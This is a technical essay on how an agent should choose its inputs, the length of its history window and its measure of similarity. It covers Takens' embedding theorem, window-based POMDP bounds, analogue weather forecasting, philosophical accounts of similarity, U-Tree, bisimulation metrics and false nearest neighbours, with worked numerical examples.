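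Using the attractor's dimension for D can greatly reduce the number of readings needed. *Takens' embedding theorem with a continuous observable* notes that the original theorem requires a "highly inflated" number of measurements when a low-dimensional attractor sits inside a smooth space of much higher dimension. In the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's three-variable model of convection, the attractor has a dimension of about 2.06. With this value for D, five readings are enough, while the original formula gives seven.

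The extended theorem holds only for "almost every" measurement. *Prevalence of Delay Embeddings with a Fixed Observation Function* (2018) explains that if a random mixture of polynomials is added to any measurement function, the windows of the altered measurement form an embedding with probability one. This result is more useful to an engineer who can choose among sensors than to an agent that can't change its sensor. The paper therefore keeps the measurement fixed, as the first coordinate of the state, and varies the system's rule instead. Its proof requires at least 4d + 2 readings, though the paper mentions earlier work suggesting that 2d + 1 should be enough.

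The system must also not have too many states that repeat themselves, a requirement that *Invariant Measures in Time-Delay Coordinates for Unique Dynamical System Identification* (2024) includes in Takens's theorem. For example, the state of a turntable that stays wherever someone leaves it is its angle. Any sensor that turns the angle into one continuously varying number must give the same number at two different angles, since the number has to return to its starting value after a full turn. Because the turntable doesn't move, a longer window only repeats that number and can't distinguish the two angles.

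An agent that can tolerate rare mistakes may need only about half as many readings. In the rough count above, k readings leave a set of confusable states with dimension 2D − k. Once k is greater than D, that set has a lower dimension than the attractor, so a state picked at random will almost never belong to it. *A probabilistic Takens theorem* (2018) examines whether fewer readings suffice when sets of probability zero can be neglected. *On the regularity of time-delayed embeddings with self-intersections* (2025) traces the idea of halving the number to Schroer, Sauer, Ott and Yorke. It also analyses an error measure well suited to similarity-based reasoning, which is how much the next windows vary among all states whose windows lie within a distance r of the present window. If that variation goes to zero as r does, close matches are a reliable guide to what comes next.

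Takens's theorem and its extension both assume exact readings from a system without randomness, so neither covers readings from a noisy sensor. Takens's theorem guarantees a finite L, the number from earlier that limits how much the state can change per unit of change in the observation. But L may be arbitrarily large, so two quite different states may have windows that differ by less than the sensor's error. For a fractal attractor, the extended version guarantees only that different states give different windows, which doesn't ensure that L is finite. *Dynamic models with p parameters are identified by 2p+1 random features* (2026) mentions later work that extends Takens's theorem to random systems and uses statistics to deal with noisy readings.

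The theorems also don't specify how far apart the readings should be, although the spacing greatly affected the error in the train's speed.

### A guarantee for worlds with chance in them

The blinking agent's lamp switches at random, so Takens's theorem doesn't apply to it. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies agents that act in random worlds and base each action on a window. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a world with hidden states in which the agent's actions affect what happens next.

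Their world has S possible states, A possible actions and O possible readings. The agent first acts at random for T steps and records what happens. It then treats each window of m readings, together with the actions between them, as if it were a state. From the record it counts how often each window followed each other window after each action, and it calculates the best policy for a world with those frequencies. The guarantee rests on two assumptions:

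- Whatever the state and action, every state has a probability of at least α of coming next, where α is above zero.
- In every state, every reading has a probability of at least β, which is also above zero.

Let V* be the expected total reward of the best policy that can use the whole history, and V(π^m) that of the policy the agent learns. With a high probability, which the designer can choose,

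V* − V(π^m) ≤ 3ε/(1 − γ)² + 4(1 − ρ)^(m−1)/(1 − γ)², where ρ = Sαβ.

The reward at each step lies between −1 and 1. Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now. It is unrelated to the γ that measured how informative a sensor is. The number ε is the permitted error in the estimated frequencies, and it can't be smaller than 2(1 − ρ)^(m−1). More data reduces the first term, but only a longer window reduces the second, which comes from using a window instead of the whole history.

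Suppose there are two states, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2. Then ρ = 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12, so each extra step multiplies the second term by 0.88, which halves it every five to six steps. With γ = 0.9, the term is 400 × 0.88^(m−1). Total rewards in this world lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can be more than 20 worse than another, and the bound is uninformative until the term drops below 20, at m = 25. It drops below 1 at m = 48.

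The data requirement grows much faster. Apart from a logarithmic factor, T must be at least

32(2 + ε)² (m + 1)² (A/β)^(2m) / (α²S²ε²).

The formula includes the fast-growing part, (A/β)^(2m), because some windows are rare. When the agent picks actions at random, a given window and next action may have a probability as low as (β/A)^m, and the agent has to estimate what follows even the rarest combinations. With two actions, A/β is 10, so each extra step of window multiplies the required record by at least 100. At m = 25, the required record is more than 10^50 steps.

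These figures are upper bounds under strong assumptions, and real agents may need far less. The simulation in the same paper shows how loose the bounds can be. It has two hidden states that switch with probability 0.05. At each step, the agent can use a probe that usually reveals the state, or choose between two actions that may gain or lose it reward. Jordan and Kamgarpour report that the best achievable reward rose as the window grew from one step to five, and that the learner came close to that reward once the record was long enough. Here α is 0.05 and β is 0.025, which makes ρ 0.0025, so the guaranteed error term falls by only 1% as the window grows from one step to five.

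The blinking agent never sees green when the lamp is red, so it doesn't satisfy the second assumption. This makes β zero, and the theorem doesn't apply. The agent's accuracy still approaches its upper limit very quickly, because a glimpse of colour is conclusive.

A window can work in a random world because wrong beliefs fade. If two agents with different histories go through the same m readings and actions, their beliefs about the state should end up close together. Jordan and Kamgarpour's proof relies on the gap between the beliefs shrinking by a factor of at least 1 − ρ at every step, but their two assumptions don't ensure this. For example, suppose a lamp switches colour with probability 0.05, and a sensor shows the right colour 99% of the time. One agent has seen only green for a long while and gives red a probability of 0.05%. Another saw red once, just before the latest green, and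 gives red 4.0%. If both now see red, their probabilities rise to 84.0% and 90.3%, so the gap grows from about four percentage points to more than six.

The influence of old history still fades over a whole window. With two states, a standard argument about hidden Markov chains shows that the remaining gap is at most (1 − α)^(m−1), which is smaller than (1 − ρ)^(m−1), so the error term in the numerical example is still valid. But a surprising reading can briefly make old history matter more, and that is when an agent with a short window is most likely to go wrong.

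Golowich and colleagues, whose proof that wrong beliefs fade came up earlier, need them to fade only on average. They start from an arbitrary belief several steps back, update it with the actions and readings since then, and compare the result with the belief that the full history would give. The two can differ widely for some histories. With this weaker requirement, the proof needs no assumption about how the world moves from state to state, and its condition on the sensor does cover the blinking agent.

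### Why close matches run out

Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012) recount in *The prediction of future from the past* that, until the First World War, weather forecasters relied largely on their memory of similar past weather patterns. Lorenz later made this practice precise with the method of analogues, in which the forecaster finds the past state most similar to today's and predicts that the weather will develop as it did then.

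In 1969 Lorenz searched for such analogues to measure how fast similar states of the atmosphere drift apart. *Probability Distributions for Analog-To-Target Distances* reports that each of his maps gave the heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 points over the Northern Hemisphere. He had two maps a day for five years, about 3,650 in all. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones". *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* explains that he had to extrapolate from the mediocre pairs to estimate how fast a small difference would grow.

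Each of Lorenz's maps recorded many values at one moment. A window of 3,000 readings from one thermometer would also give an agent 3,000 numbers to match, and the reasoning about scarcity still applies, with one important qualification discussed below.

In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated how long a record would have to be. Let p be the chance that two arbitrary states match closely enough in one independent respect, and let D be the number of independent respects. They match in all of them with probability p^D. The chance that none of N independent past cases matches is (1 − p^D)^N, and setting this to 5% gives, in the form that Platzer and colleagues restate,

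N ≈ 3/p^D.

With p = 0.1 and D = 3, the forecaster needs 3,000 past cases, or about four years of maps at two a day. With D = 10, the forecaster needs 30 billion cases, or about 41 million years of maps. Both figures are underestimates, because the morning and evening maps from the same day are hardly independent, and because a good analogue for a January day has to come from a similar time of year.

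Van den Dool estimated that it would take about 10^30 years to find two maps of the whole Northern Hemisphere that matched within the measurement error of the time. With a record of 10 to 100 years, a forecaster could expect good matches only over a small area, or in two or three independent respects. A forecaster in Brittany may therefore do better to match the local winds than those of the whole hemisphere, at least when forecasting the next few hours. Distant winds matter for next week's weather, but including them makes good matches harder to find.

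Cecconi and colleagues show that the number of effective dimensions, not chaos, is what makes a match hard to find. They simulated a simplified atmosphere with variables arranged in a ring. With their settings, the attractor had dimension 6.6 when there were 20 variables and only 3.1 when there were 21. They looked for a past state within 1% of the attractor's size. A record of 100 states was long enough with 21 variables, but 10 million states were not enough with 20. The required record grows like (1/r)^D, where r is the permitted distance and D is the attractor's dimension. Halving the distance therefore takes about 9 times as much data with 21 variables and 97 times as much with 20. Chaos determines how long a prediction from a match stays good.

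In a system without noise, successive readings in a long window aren't independent. Platzer and colleagues work out that the dimension of what an agent observes is typically the smaller of the number of independent measurements and the attractor's dimension. If the attractor has dimension 3, going from one reading to three makes matches scarcer, but going from three to thirty shouldn't make them much scarcer, because the later readings follow from the earlier ones.

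Noise removes this advantage. Suppose the system returns to exactly the same state, and every reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The typical straight-line distance between the windows from the two visits is √(2k), where k is the number of readings in each window. That is 1.4 for one reading, 4.5 for ten and 14 for a hundred, even though the state is the same. Random events in the world have a similar effect. The blinking agent's eyelids add an independent coin toss to its window at every step, which is a large part of why the number of different windows grows so fast.

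Finding several close precedents requires still more cases or fewer dimensions. Platzer and colleagues find that in D dimensions, the distance to the k-th nearest of N past cases is roughly (k/N)^(1/D), in suitable units. If 10,000 cases provide one good enough match in 10 dimensions, getting 25 equally good matches from the same record requires cutting the dimensions to 6. Forecasters who use analogues now usually reduce the dimensions before they search, then combine a few tens of matches instead of relying on the nearest one.

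A rough match is sometimes good enough. Cecconi and colleagues also simulated a system in which five large, slow variables interact with fifty small, fast ones. The effective dimension was about ten for a close match on all the variables but only about three for a rough match, which still sufficed to predict the slow variables. They explain the success of tide tables the same way. The sea contains many small eddies, but the tides have an effective dimension of only three or four at the scale that matters to a ship, so nineteenth-century scientists could predict water levels from past records. An agent that needs to know about only the slow part of the world can therefore accept a looser match and use a longer window.

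### How far back human vision reaches

People also use recent input to interpret what they see, though their vision seems to blend it with current input instead of keeping the two separate. In *Serial Dependence in Visual Perception* (2014), Jason Fischer and David Whitney showed volunteers a series of striped patches and asked them to turn a bar to match the angle of each. The angles were random, so earlier patches carried no information about later ones. Even so, the answers were biased towards the angles of recent patches, especially those close in time and place.

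In *Illusion of Visual Stability through Active Perceptual Serial Dependence* (2022), Manassi and Whitney tested how people perceive an object that changes slowly. Volunteers watched 30-second videos of a face that gradually grew older or younger, then judged its age at the end. Their answers leaned towards how the face had looked up to 15 seconds earlier.

A much shorter span would be enough to bridge blinks. Blending over a longer span makes sense if the things people look at mostly stay the same and each glimpse is unreliable, because averaging then removes errors. The faces in the videos were changing, so the viewers lagged behind.

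These experiments measured how long old input keeps affecting judgements about the present, so they don't justify giving a robot a 15-second window. People can deliberately remember much older things, such as having walked to the edge of a cliff. Unlike a window, a blend doesn't increase the number of inputs to match, so precedents stay common, but you can't tell from it whether the face was getting older or younger.

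### A rule for the length

Someone designing an agent could start with the shortest span that should contain the information needed to identify the state. For the blinking agent, the span should go back far enough that its eyes were probably open at least once. For a moving object, it should include two or more readings far enough apart that the motion between them exceeds the sensor's error. If the system is nearly free of noise and the attractor's dimension, D, is known, the designer would need a special reason to use many more than 2D + 1 readings.

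From there, the designer can lengthen the window one step at a time, as long as each extra step noticeably improves predictions on cases the agent hasn't used for matching, and common windows still have about ten precedents. The number ten is a judgement, and it should be higher if the outcomes of similar cases vary a lot, while one may be enough if they never vary. Methods such as counting false nearest neighbours can help show when a window is still too short.

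With 100 steps of experience, the rule gives the blinking agent a window of two steps, because an all-red window of that length occurs about 12 times and one of three steps only about 6 times. With 1,000 steps of experience, the window can be five steps long. With 10,000 steps, the agent would have enough precedents for a window of eight, but the steps beyond the fifth add less than one percentage point in total, so there is little reason to include them.

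If even the shortest adequate window has too few precedents, the designer has to drop some inputs, accept rougher matches or collect more data. Shortening the window further would produce plenty of matches, but many would be false, and the agent would have no sign that anything was wrong. If the window is too long, the agent can tell that it has no precedent and stop to look around, which is safer near a cliff.

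## Choose how similarity is measured

The blinking agent can have the right inputs over the right window and still learn from the wrong past cases. Suppose it uses a window of four steps and looks for the past windows most like its present one. The obvious measure is the number of places in which two windows differ. With the oldest step written first, this gives:

| Windows compared | Places that differ | Chance that the lamp is red now |
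|---|---|---|
| red, dark, dark, dark and green, dark, dark, dark | 1 of 4 | 86% and 14% |
| red, dark, red, dark and dark, red, dark, red | 4 of 4 | 95% and 100% |

By this count, two windows that indicate opposite colours are nearly identical, while two that both indicate red are as different as possible. Although recent readings usually matter more, giving them more weight makes the problem worse here, because the only informative reading in "red, dark, dark, dark" is the oldest.

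The agent does much better if it replaces the window with the last colour it saw and how long ago it saw it. In a window of m steps, it could have last seen either of the two colours at any of the m steps, or seen no colour at all. That makes 2m + 1 cases instead of 3^m, or 9 instead of 81 for a window of four steps. The agent loses no useful information, since only its latest look matters.

It also gains precedents, because it can now treat all the moments at which it sees red as alike, whatever it saw before them.

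However, only someone who already knows how the lamp works could have written this rule. An agent that doesn't know has to find out for itself which differences matter.

### Similar in which respects?

Nelson Goodman thought that calling two things similar means almost nothing until someone names the respect in which they are similar. In his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (translated into French in 2020 as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*), he argues that "similar" can't mean sharing at least one property, because any two things do, or sharing every property, because no two things do.

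Counting shared properties doesn't help either. Goodman treats a property as a class of things. In a world of n things, a class that contains both a and b can include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so a and b belong together to exactly 2^(n−2) classes. This number is the same for every pair, so by this count a raven is as similar to a teapot as to another raven.

Goodman argues that counting only the properties people care about wouldn't give a single measure of similarity, because importance shifts with context and interest. At an airport, an onlooker may compare suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination. In another of his examples, two glasses hold colourless liquids and a third holds a red one. The colourless liquids look more alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with vegetable dye.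 A thirsty person should group the two glasses of water together.

Once we name the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. "These two things are similar in being red" just means that both are red. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) quotes Goodman's remark that "is similar to" functions as "little more than a blank to be filled".

Goodman applies the same argument to prediction. He is certain that the future will be like the past, but not in what way. We can draw a curve through a few measurements on a graph and any next point we choose, and that point will then resemble the earlier ones in lying on the curve. So we can't use similarity to decide what to predict, and Goodman suggests that our practice of prediction may instead set our standards of similarity. An agent can apply this by counting two observations as similar to the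 extent that such observations have been useful for predicting one another.

Medin and colleagues take Goodman's criticism seriously but think similarity is still a useful concept, because the process of comparing things systematically determines the respects in which they are compared. They cite an experiment in which people judged a snake and a raccoon much less similar without context than when thinking about pets. In another, novices sorted physics problems by surface features, while experts sorted them by the underlying principles. Even infants of 10 to 12 months switched from grouping cups by overall likeness to grouping them by what the bottom of a cup does, once they had experience of it.

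These findings answer a psychologist's worry that similarity is too flexible to explain anything. They are less useful to someone designing an agent, because a person can systematically choose the respect in which to compare things and still choose the wrong one, as the novices did.

### When "similar" means prompting the same response

Quine needed a notion of similarity for his account of language, since a pattern of stimulation hardly ever repeats exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* explains that he distinguished two kinds. *Receptual* similarity is physical likeness between patterns of stimulation. *Perceptual* similarity is, roughly, a tendency to prompt the same response. On two occasions, a driver's eyes may receive almost the same light, except that a traffic light is red on one and green on the other. The occasions are receptually similar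 but not perceptually similar, because the driver stops at red and drives on at green.

The blinking agent's simple count of differences measures receptual similarity, and the traffic lights are a more familiar example of the same failure. The agent can't use perceptual similarity to decide how to respond, because two observations are perceptually similar when the agent responds to them in the same way. For this reason, Quine accepted that his notion of perceptual similarity can't explain behaviour.

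Hylton and Kemp (2023), in *Notes to Willard Van Orman Quine*, give a more exact and less circular definition. Pattern A is perceptually more similar to B than to C if the subject responds to A in a way they have learnt to respond to patterns physically like B, but not in a way they have learnt to respond to patterns physically like C. Learning therefore still has to start from physical likeness.

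Defining similarity by the agent's response doesn't automatically guarantee that similar observations indicate similar states. Suppose someone steps forward whenever it is dark. A dark bedroom and a dark cliff edge prompt the same response, so they are perceptually similar for this person, but the states are still different. Whether the guarantee holds depends on how well the agent's responses fit the world.

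Quine used natural selection to explain why people's standards of similarity match one another, and he thought it had also produced some of this fit. In a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that our sense of similarity changes as we grow up, and that science eventually replaces it with standards based on theory.

An agent without that ancestry can define similarity by what followed past observations, whatever it did in response to them. But it doesn't yet know what will follow the present observation, so it needs a rule, learnt from what followed earlier ones, that it can apply straight away.

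### A theory that starts from a similarity function

Case-based decision theory, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1995, shows how much depends on this rule. The agent remembers past cases, each consisting of a problem q, an act a and a result r. Faced with a new problem p, it gives each act the score

U(a) = the sum of s(p, q) × u(r) over all past cases in which it chose a,

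and picks the act with the highest score. Here u(r) is how good the result was, and s(p, q) is how similar the old problem is to the new one.

Suppose the commuter on the crowded platform remembers three cases:

| Crowd | What she did | How good the result was |
|---|---|---|
| stranded passengers | waited for the train | −10 |
| football fans | waited for the train | +5 |
| stranded passengers | walked to the bus | +2 |

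Today the platform is full of football fans. If she measures similarity by the size of the crowd, all three cases have a similarity of 1. Waiting then scores −10 + 5 = −5 and the bus scores 2, so she walks to the bus unnecessarily. If she gives cases with the same kind of crowd a similarity of 1 and the others 0.1, waiting scores 0.1 × (−10) + 5 = 4 and the bus scores 0.2, so she waits.

The commuter can use the theory to make decisions from a similarity function, but has to get the function from somewhere else. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that if an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms, an observer can work out the agent's similarity function from those choices. Like Quine's perceptual similarity, this function describes how the agent groups its cases, and the agent may group them badly.

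### Letting the rewards choose the map

Hutter wants an agent to find its own way of grouping histories. He considers maps Φ that take the agent's whole history h and return a state Φ(h), which is the agent's summary of that history, not the state of the world. The agent treats two histories with the same summary as the same case, so it ignores every difference that Φ leaves out.

A good map keeps enough information to predict what will happen next. In chess against an opponent with a fixed way of playing, the current position is enough. In classical physics, the positions of objects at two successive moments are enough, as they were for the train. In a trial of a medical treatment, the agent needs only the number of patients with each result, not their order. Keeping the whole history is always enough, but then no case recurs.

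An agent with a camera can't predict the next image exactly, but an approximately correct prediction is enough. Hutter points out that what counts as "approximately" has to depend on context. Tiny differences between two images don't matter to someone driving a car, but they matter a great deal to someone buying a painting, who needs to know whether it is the original or a copy.

His way round this is to judge maps by how well they help to predict rewards. He measures this in bits, as the length of the shortest practical record of what happened:

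Cost(Φ) = bits to record the states, given the actions + bits to record the rewards, given the states and actions + bits to describe Φ itself.

Predictable sequences need fewer bits. A sequence of fair coin tosses takes one bit per toss, one in which four symbols are equally common takes two bits per symbol, and one that never varies takes none. The record must also include the symbol frequencies, which take about (m − 1)/2 × log₂ n bits for a sequence of n symbols drawn from m kinds.

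The best map Φ makes an intermediate number of distinctions. If Φ puts everything into one state, the states take no space to record, but the rewards look random and take a lot of space. If Φ makes very fine distinctions, the rewards may be easy to predict, but there are so many states that recording their frequencies takes more space than it saves.

### Hutter's example, worked through

At each step, an agent sees 0 or 1, as if from a fair coin toss. Its reward is twice the previous digit plus the present one, so "1, 0" earns 2 and "1, 1" earns 3. There is only one action. The candidates for the map Φ keep the last k digits, and Hutter ignores the length of Φ's description.

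- With k = 0, the agent keeps nothing. The four rewards are equally common, so each takes two bits. The total is 2n + 1.5 log n.
- With k = 1, the present digit narrows each reward down to two possibilities, which saves one bit per step. But recording the digit costs one bit per step, so the agent gains nothing. The total is 2n + 4 log(n/2).
- With k = 2, the reward follows from the state and takes no bits of its own. The states still take only one bit per step, because each shares a digit with the one before. The total is n + 12 log(n/4).
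- With k = 3, the agent predicts rewards no better, and it has eight states to keep track of instead of four. The total is n + 40 log(n/8).

For records of three lengths, the totals in bits are:

| Digits kept | 16 steps | 64 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 137 | 2,063 |
| 1 | 44 | 148 | 2,084 |
| 2 | 40 | 112 | 1,120 |
| 3 | 56 | 184 | 1,304 |

After 16 steps, the agent has too little evidence to justify any distinctions, so ignoring the digits is best. By 64 steps, keeping two digits is clearly best. Keeping three is still worse than keeping none, although three digits contain everything the agent needs. The cost function balances detail against evidence, as the rule for window length in the previous section does, but it doesn't require choosing a minimum number of precedents.

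Hutter's measure has a drawback for agents near cliffs, because the number of bits depends on how often each reward occurs, not on how large it is. If an agent falls once in a thousand steps and otherwise gets a constant reward, recording the falls takes about 11 bits per thousand steps, whether the falls are minor or fatal. A map that leaves out the warning signs of a fall therefore loses very little by this measure.

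*Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) reports the first experiments with this approach and changes the cost function. It multiplies the bits for states by a small number α and the bits for rewards by 1 − α, so that predicting rewards counts for more. In the example with the digits, α = 0.1 gives a cost per step of 1.8 bits for k = 0, 1 bit for k = 1 and 0.1 bits for k = 2, ignoring logarithmic terms. Keeping one digit is now better than keeping none, which helps a program that improves its map by small changes, since it no longer has to accept a worse map on the way to a better one. The size of a reward still makes no difference.

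Nguyen and colleagues use maps that are trees covering a variable length of history. With two actions and two possible readings, their formula gives 5 trees of depth two, 677 of depth four and about 210 billion of depth six. Because checking every tree is impractical, their program makes small changes, splitting and merging branches at random and mostly keeping the changes that lower the cost. On four test problems, it did better than U-Tree, an older tree-building program. It was competitive with an approximation of AIXI that averages over all trees up to a chosen depth, and used less time and memory than that approximation.

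### Splitting cases only where the reward differs

U-Tree uses a simple rule for deciding what counts as similar. Andrew McCallum had introduced the idea earlier, in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (1993). The learner in that paper splits one of its internal states in two only if doing so helps it predict utility, meaning future reward. It therefore builds only as much memory as the task requires, rather than trying to model everything it can perceive.

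McCallum's *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (1996) describes U-Tree, a program that stores every step of its experience and begins by treating all steps as alike. It then tests questions such as "What was the second part of my reading one step ago?" or "What did I do two steps ago?" For each question, it provisionally sorts the stored steps by the answer and compares the rewards that followed. If a statistical test indicates that the groups' rewards come from different distributions, the program keeps the question. Otherwise it continues to treat those steps as alike.

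Suppose the blinking agent earns a reward for naming the lamp's colour. The tree first splits on the current observation, which is red, green or dark. If it is red or green, earlier observations don't change the expected reward, so those branches end there. If it is dark, the previous observation helps predict the reward, so the tree splits on that next, and so on back to the last time the agent saw the lamp. With enough data and a limit of m steps, the tree ends in the 2m + 1 cases from the start of this section, without the agent being told how the lamp works.

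McCallum tested U-Tree on a simulated four-lane highway, where the program steers a car among faster and slower trucks but can't control the car's speed. It sees only what it chooses to look at, so it has to remember what it saw in other lanes. It loses 10 points for scraping a truck and 1 point whenever a truck behind it honks, and otherwise gains 0.1. There are more than 2,500 possible readings, and the task sometimes requires three steps of memory, so a fixed three-step window would produce nearly 16 billion cases (2,500³). U-Tree used 143, and it drove better than rules that an expert had spent two hours writing.

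Part of the saving comes from evaluating each component of a reading separately. U-Tree can use the distance to a truck, for instance, and ignore its colour. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) notes that McCallum's earlier tree-building program couldn't do this.

A program that tests one question at a time can miss distinctions that matter only in combination. Suppose an agent earns a reward for pressing a button when two lamps match, and each lamp is equally likely to be red or green. Knowing one lamp's colour doesn't change the expected reward for pressing, so testing a question about either lamp alone would show no benefit. U-Tree can avoid this by testing several questions together.

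Methods that split states also need a lot of experience. In *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum (1995) calls the very large number of training steps a chief disadvantage of several such methods, including his own from 1993. Until it has enough data, the learner treats cases it should distinguish as the same, which is risky if one of them is a cliff.

### A distance based on consequences

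U-Tree treats two cases as either alike or different, without measuring how similar they are. When an agent faces a new case, knowing which past case is most similar may still help.

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define such a distance for worlds in which the agent can see the state. They start from an older notion called bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are bisimilar in turn. This is too strict for most purposes, because a difference of a millionth in one probability is enough to break it. They therefore measure how far two states are from being bisimilar:

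d(s, s′) = the largest value, over all actions, of c_R × (difference in reward) + c_T × (distance between the probabilities of the next states).

The constants c_R and c_T set how much each part counts. The distance between two sets of probabilities is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where moving an amount x of probability from state u to state v takes x × d(u, v) of work. Since d appears on both sides of the formula, the calculation starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they converge.

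For example, suppose a robot has a 50% chance of reaching its charger from corridor A and a 49% chance from corridor B, and otherwise ends up in a dead end. It stays wherever it arrives, earning a reward of 1 per step at the charger and nothing in the dead end or the corridors. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, and the weights are c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.9.

The distance between the charger and the dead end satisfies d = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × d, so d = 1. To turn corridor A's probabilities into corridor B's, we must move 0.01 of probability from the charger to the dead end. The distance between the corridors is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009, so the robot can safely use what it learnt in one corridor in the other.

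Ferns and colleagues prove that, if c_T is at least as large as the discount factor, the best achievable total rewards from two states differ by at most d/c_R. For the corridors, this limit is 0.009/0.1 = 0.09, which is exactly the difference between the actual totals of 4.5 and 4.41. The bound has the same form as the continuity condition for the fuel gauge, with future reward in place of the amount of fuel.

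To calculate these distances, the agent must already know how likely each action is to lead to each state. Hutter notes this in explaining why his cost function is easier to apply. Calculating the distances is also slow. Ferns and colleagues tried a simpler distance that took between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the time, but when the discount factor was high, the simpler distance jumped from merging no states to merging all of them.

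Taking the largest value over all actions can also separate states unnecessarily. Two station platforms that differ only in what happens to someone who jumps onto the track would count as very different by this measure, although no sensible commuter would jump.

*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the distance so that it can compare a state in one world with a state in another. An agent with a model of both worlds could use this after its surroundings have changed, for instance to work out which lessons from an old building apply in a new one.

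### Comparing what the agent expects to see

A reward-based measure is of little use to an agent that rarely gets rewards or doesn't yet know its task. Such an agent can instead compare histories by what it should expect to observe after each one.

Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed this in 2001 and called it "predictive state representations". A *test* is a series of actions and readings. Its prediction is the probability that the agent would get those readings if it took those actions. The agent summarizes its history as a list of predictions for a few chosen tests. The list is adequate if the predictions for all other tests follow from it. A world with a finite number of hidden states always has an adequate list with no more tests than states.

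For the blinking agent, two tests are enough: seeing red at the next step and seeing green at the next step. If the lamp is red now with probability p, it will be red at the next step with probability 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p), and the agent's eyes will be open half the time. The chance of seeing red next is therefore 0.025 + 0.45p. For the four windows from the start of this section, that gives:

| Window | Chance of seeing red next |
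|---|---|
| red, dark, dark, dark | 41.4% |
| green, dark, dark, dark | 8.6% |
| red, dark, red, dark | 45.3% |
| dark, red, dark, red | 47.5% |

The windows that differ in one place are now about 33 percentage points apart, and those that differ in every place are about 2 points apart, which reverses the order the simple count gave. The agent can check these predictions by waiting to see what happens, so nobody has to tell it the lamp's true colour.

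The disadvantage is that the agent also keeps distinctions it has no use for. If the agent can hear a clock ticking next to the lamp, an adequate list has to predict the ticks as well. The readings also have to include rewards, or the agent will merge places that look and sound the same but give different rewards.

### Comparing what the agent should do

*DSSP* observed that states that look the same may call for the same action. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) bases a measure of similarity on this idea, for language-model assistants that can't reread every past conversation before each answer. Such systems usually look up past material that resembles the present question. On a test of long conversations, the paper reports a correlation of only 0.103 between how alike two histories looked and whether the evidence they called for was compatible. With the same budget, retrieval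 by description found 66% of the evidence needed for the answers, while the paper's method, DeMem, found 83%.

In the paper's theory, two histories can share a place in memory if some single action is good enough for both. For each history h and action a, let the loss be how much less reward a earns than the best action would. The distance between h and h′ is then

the smallest value, over all actions a, of the larger of loss(h, a) and loss(h′, a).

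Suppose that in the dark bedroom, stepping forward is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0.8. At the cliff, stepping forward is worth 0 and standing still is worth 1. If the agent steps forward in both places, the larger of its two losses is 1. If it stands still in both, the larger loss is 0.2. The distance is therefore 0.2, and an agent that can accept a loss of that size can stand still whenever it is dark, without having to tell the bedroom from the cliff.

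Comparing histories two at a time isn't enough to form larger groups, because each pair among three histories may share a good action even when no single action suits all three. Goodman called this pattern imperfect community. The paper also proves that finding the best way to sort histories into a limited number of groups is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. DeMem therefore uses a reasonable grouping rather than searching for the best one, and splits a group only when the data show that two histories in it can't share a good action.

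This measure lets the agent merge the most, but it ties the resulting groups to a particular task. An agent that only has to avoid falling can treat all dark places as the same. If someone then asks it to fetch a coat from the bedroom wardrobe, it needs the distinctions it ignored. It can recover them if it has kept its raw history and uses the groups only as an index to it; otherwise, it has to learn its way around the room again.

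## Test the chosen observation on data

Once someone has chosen the inputs, the window and the similarity measure, they still need to check whether close matches come from similar states. If the states are visible, they can compare the state behind each observation with the state behind its nearest match. The states are usually hidden, but an agent can look in its own record for signs that two matching observations came from different states. Different states that look alike now often looked different a moment ago, will look different a moment later, or respond differently to the same action.

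### Lengthen both windows

In 1992 Matthew Kennel, Reggie Brown and Henry Abarbanel published a test of this kind, the method of false nearest neighbours. It needs only a record of readings:

1. Start with windows of one reading.
2. For each window in the record, find the closest other window.
3. Lengthen both windows by one reading and compare the two readings just added.
4. If these are much further apart than the original windows were, count the match as false.
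5. If more than a small share of matches are false, make all the windows one reading longer and go back to step 2.

*Detecting chaos in a complex system* (2013) gives the usual settings. A match is false if the added readings differ by more than 10 times the distance between the windows. It is also false if the lengthened windows are further apart than twice the standard deviation of the whole record, since such windows were never close. The window is long enough once fewer than 1% of matches are false.

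For example, suppose a Ferris wheel turns at a steady speed and a sensor reports the height of one cabin. The height is cos θ, where θ is the angle the cabin has turned since the top, so the reading is 1 at the top and −1 at the bottom. The cabin is going down at 60° and up at 300°, but the reading is 0.5 both times, so these two moments match perfectly when the window is one reading.

Kennel, Brown and Abarbanel lengthen the windows forwards. Lengthening them backwards works just as well here and suits an agent that has to act before the next reading arrives. The reading from 10° earlier is 0.643 for the cabin going down and 0.342 for the cabin going up. The two windows were identical but now differ by 0.301, so the match was false. With windows of two readings, the closest match comes from nearly the same angle on another turn of the wheel. These matches stay close when the windows get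 longer again, so the test stops at two readings.

How well the second reading works depends on how much earlier it comes:

| Turn between readings | Earlier reading, going down | Earlier reading, going up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0.030 |
| 10° | 0.643 | 0.342 | 0.301 |
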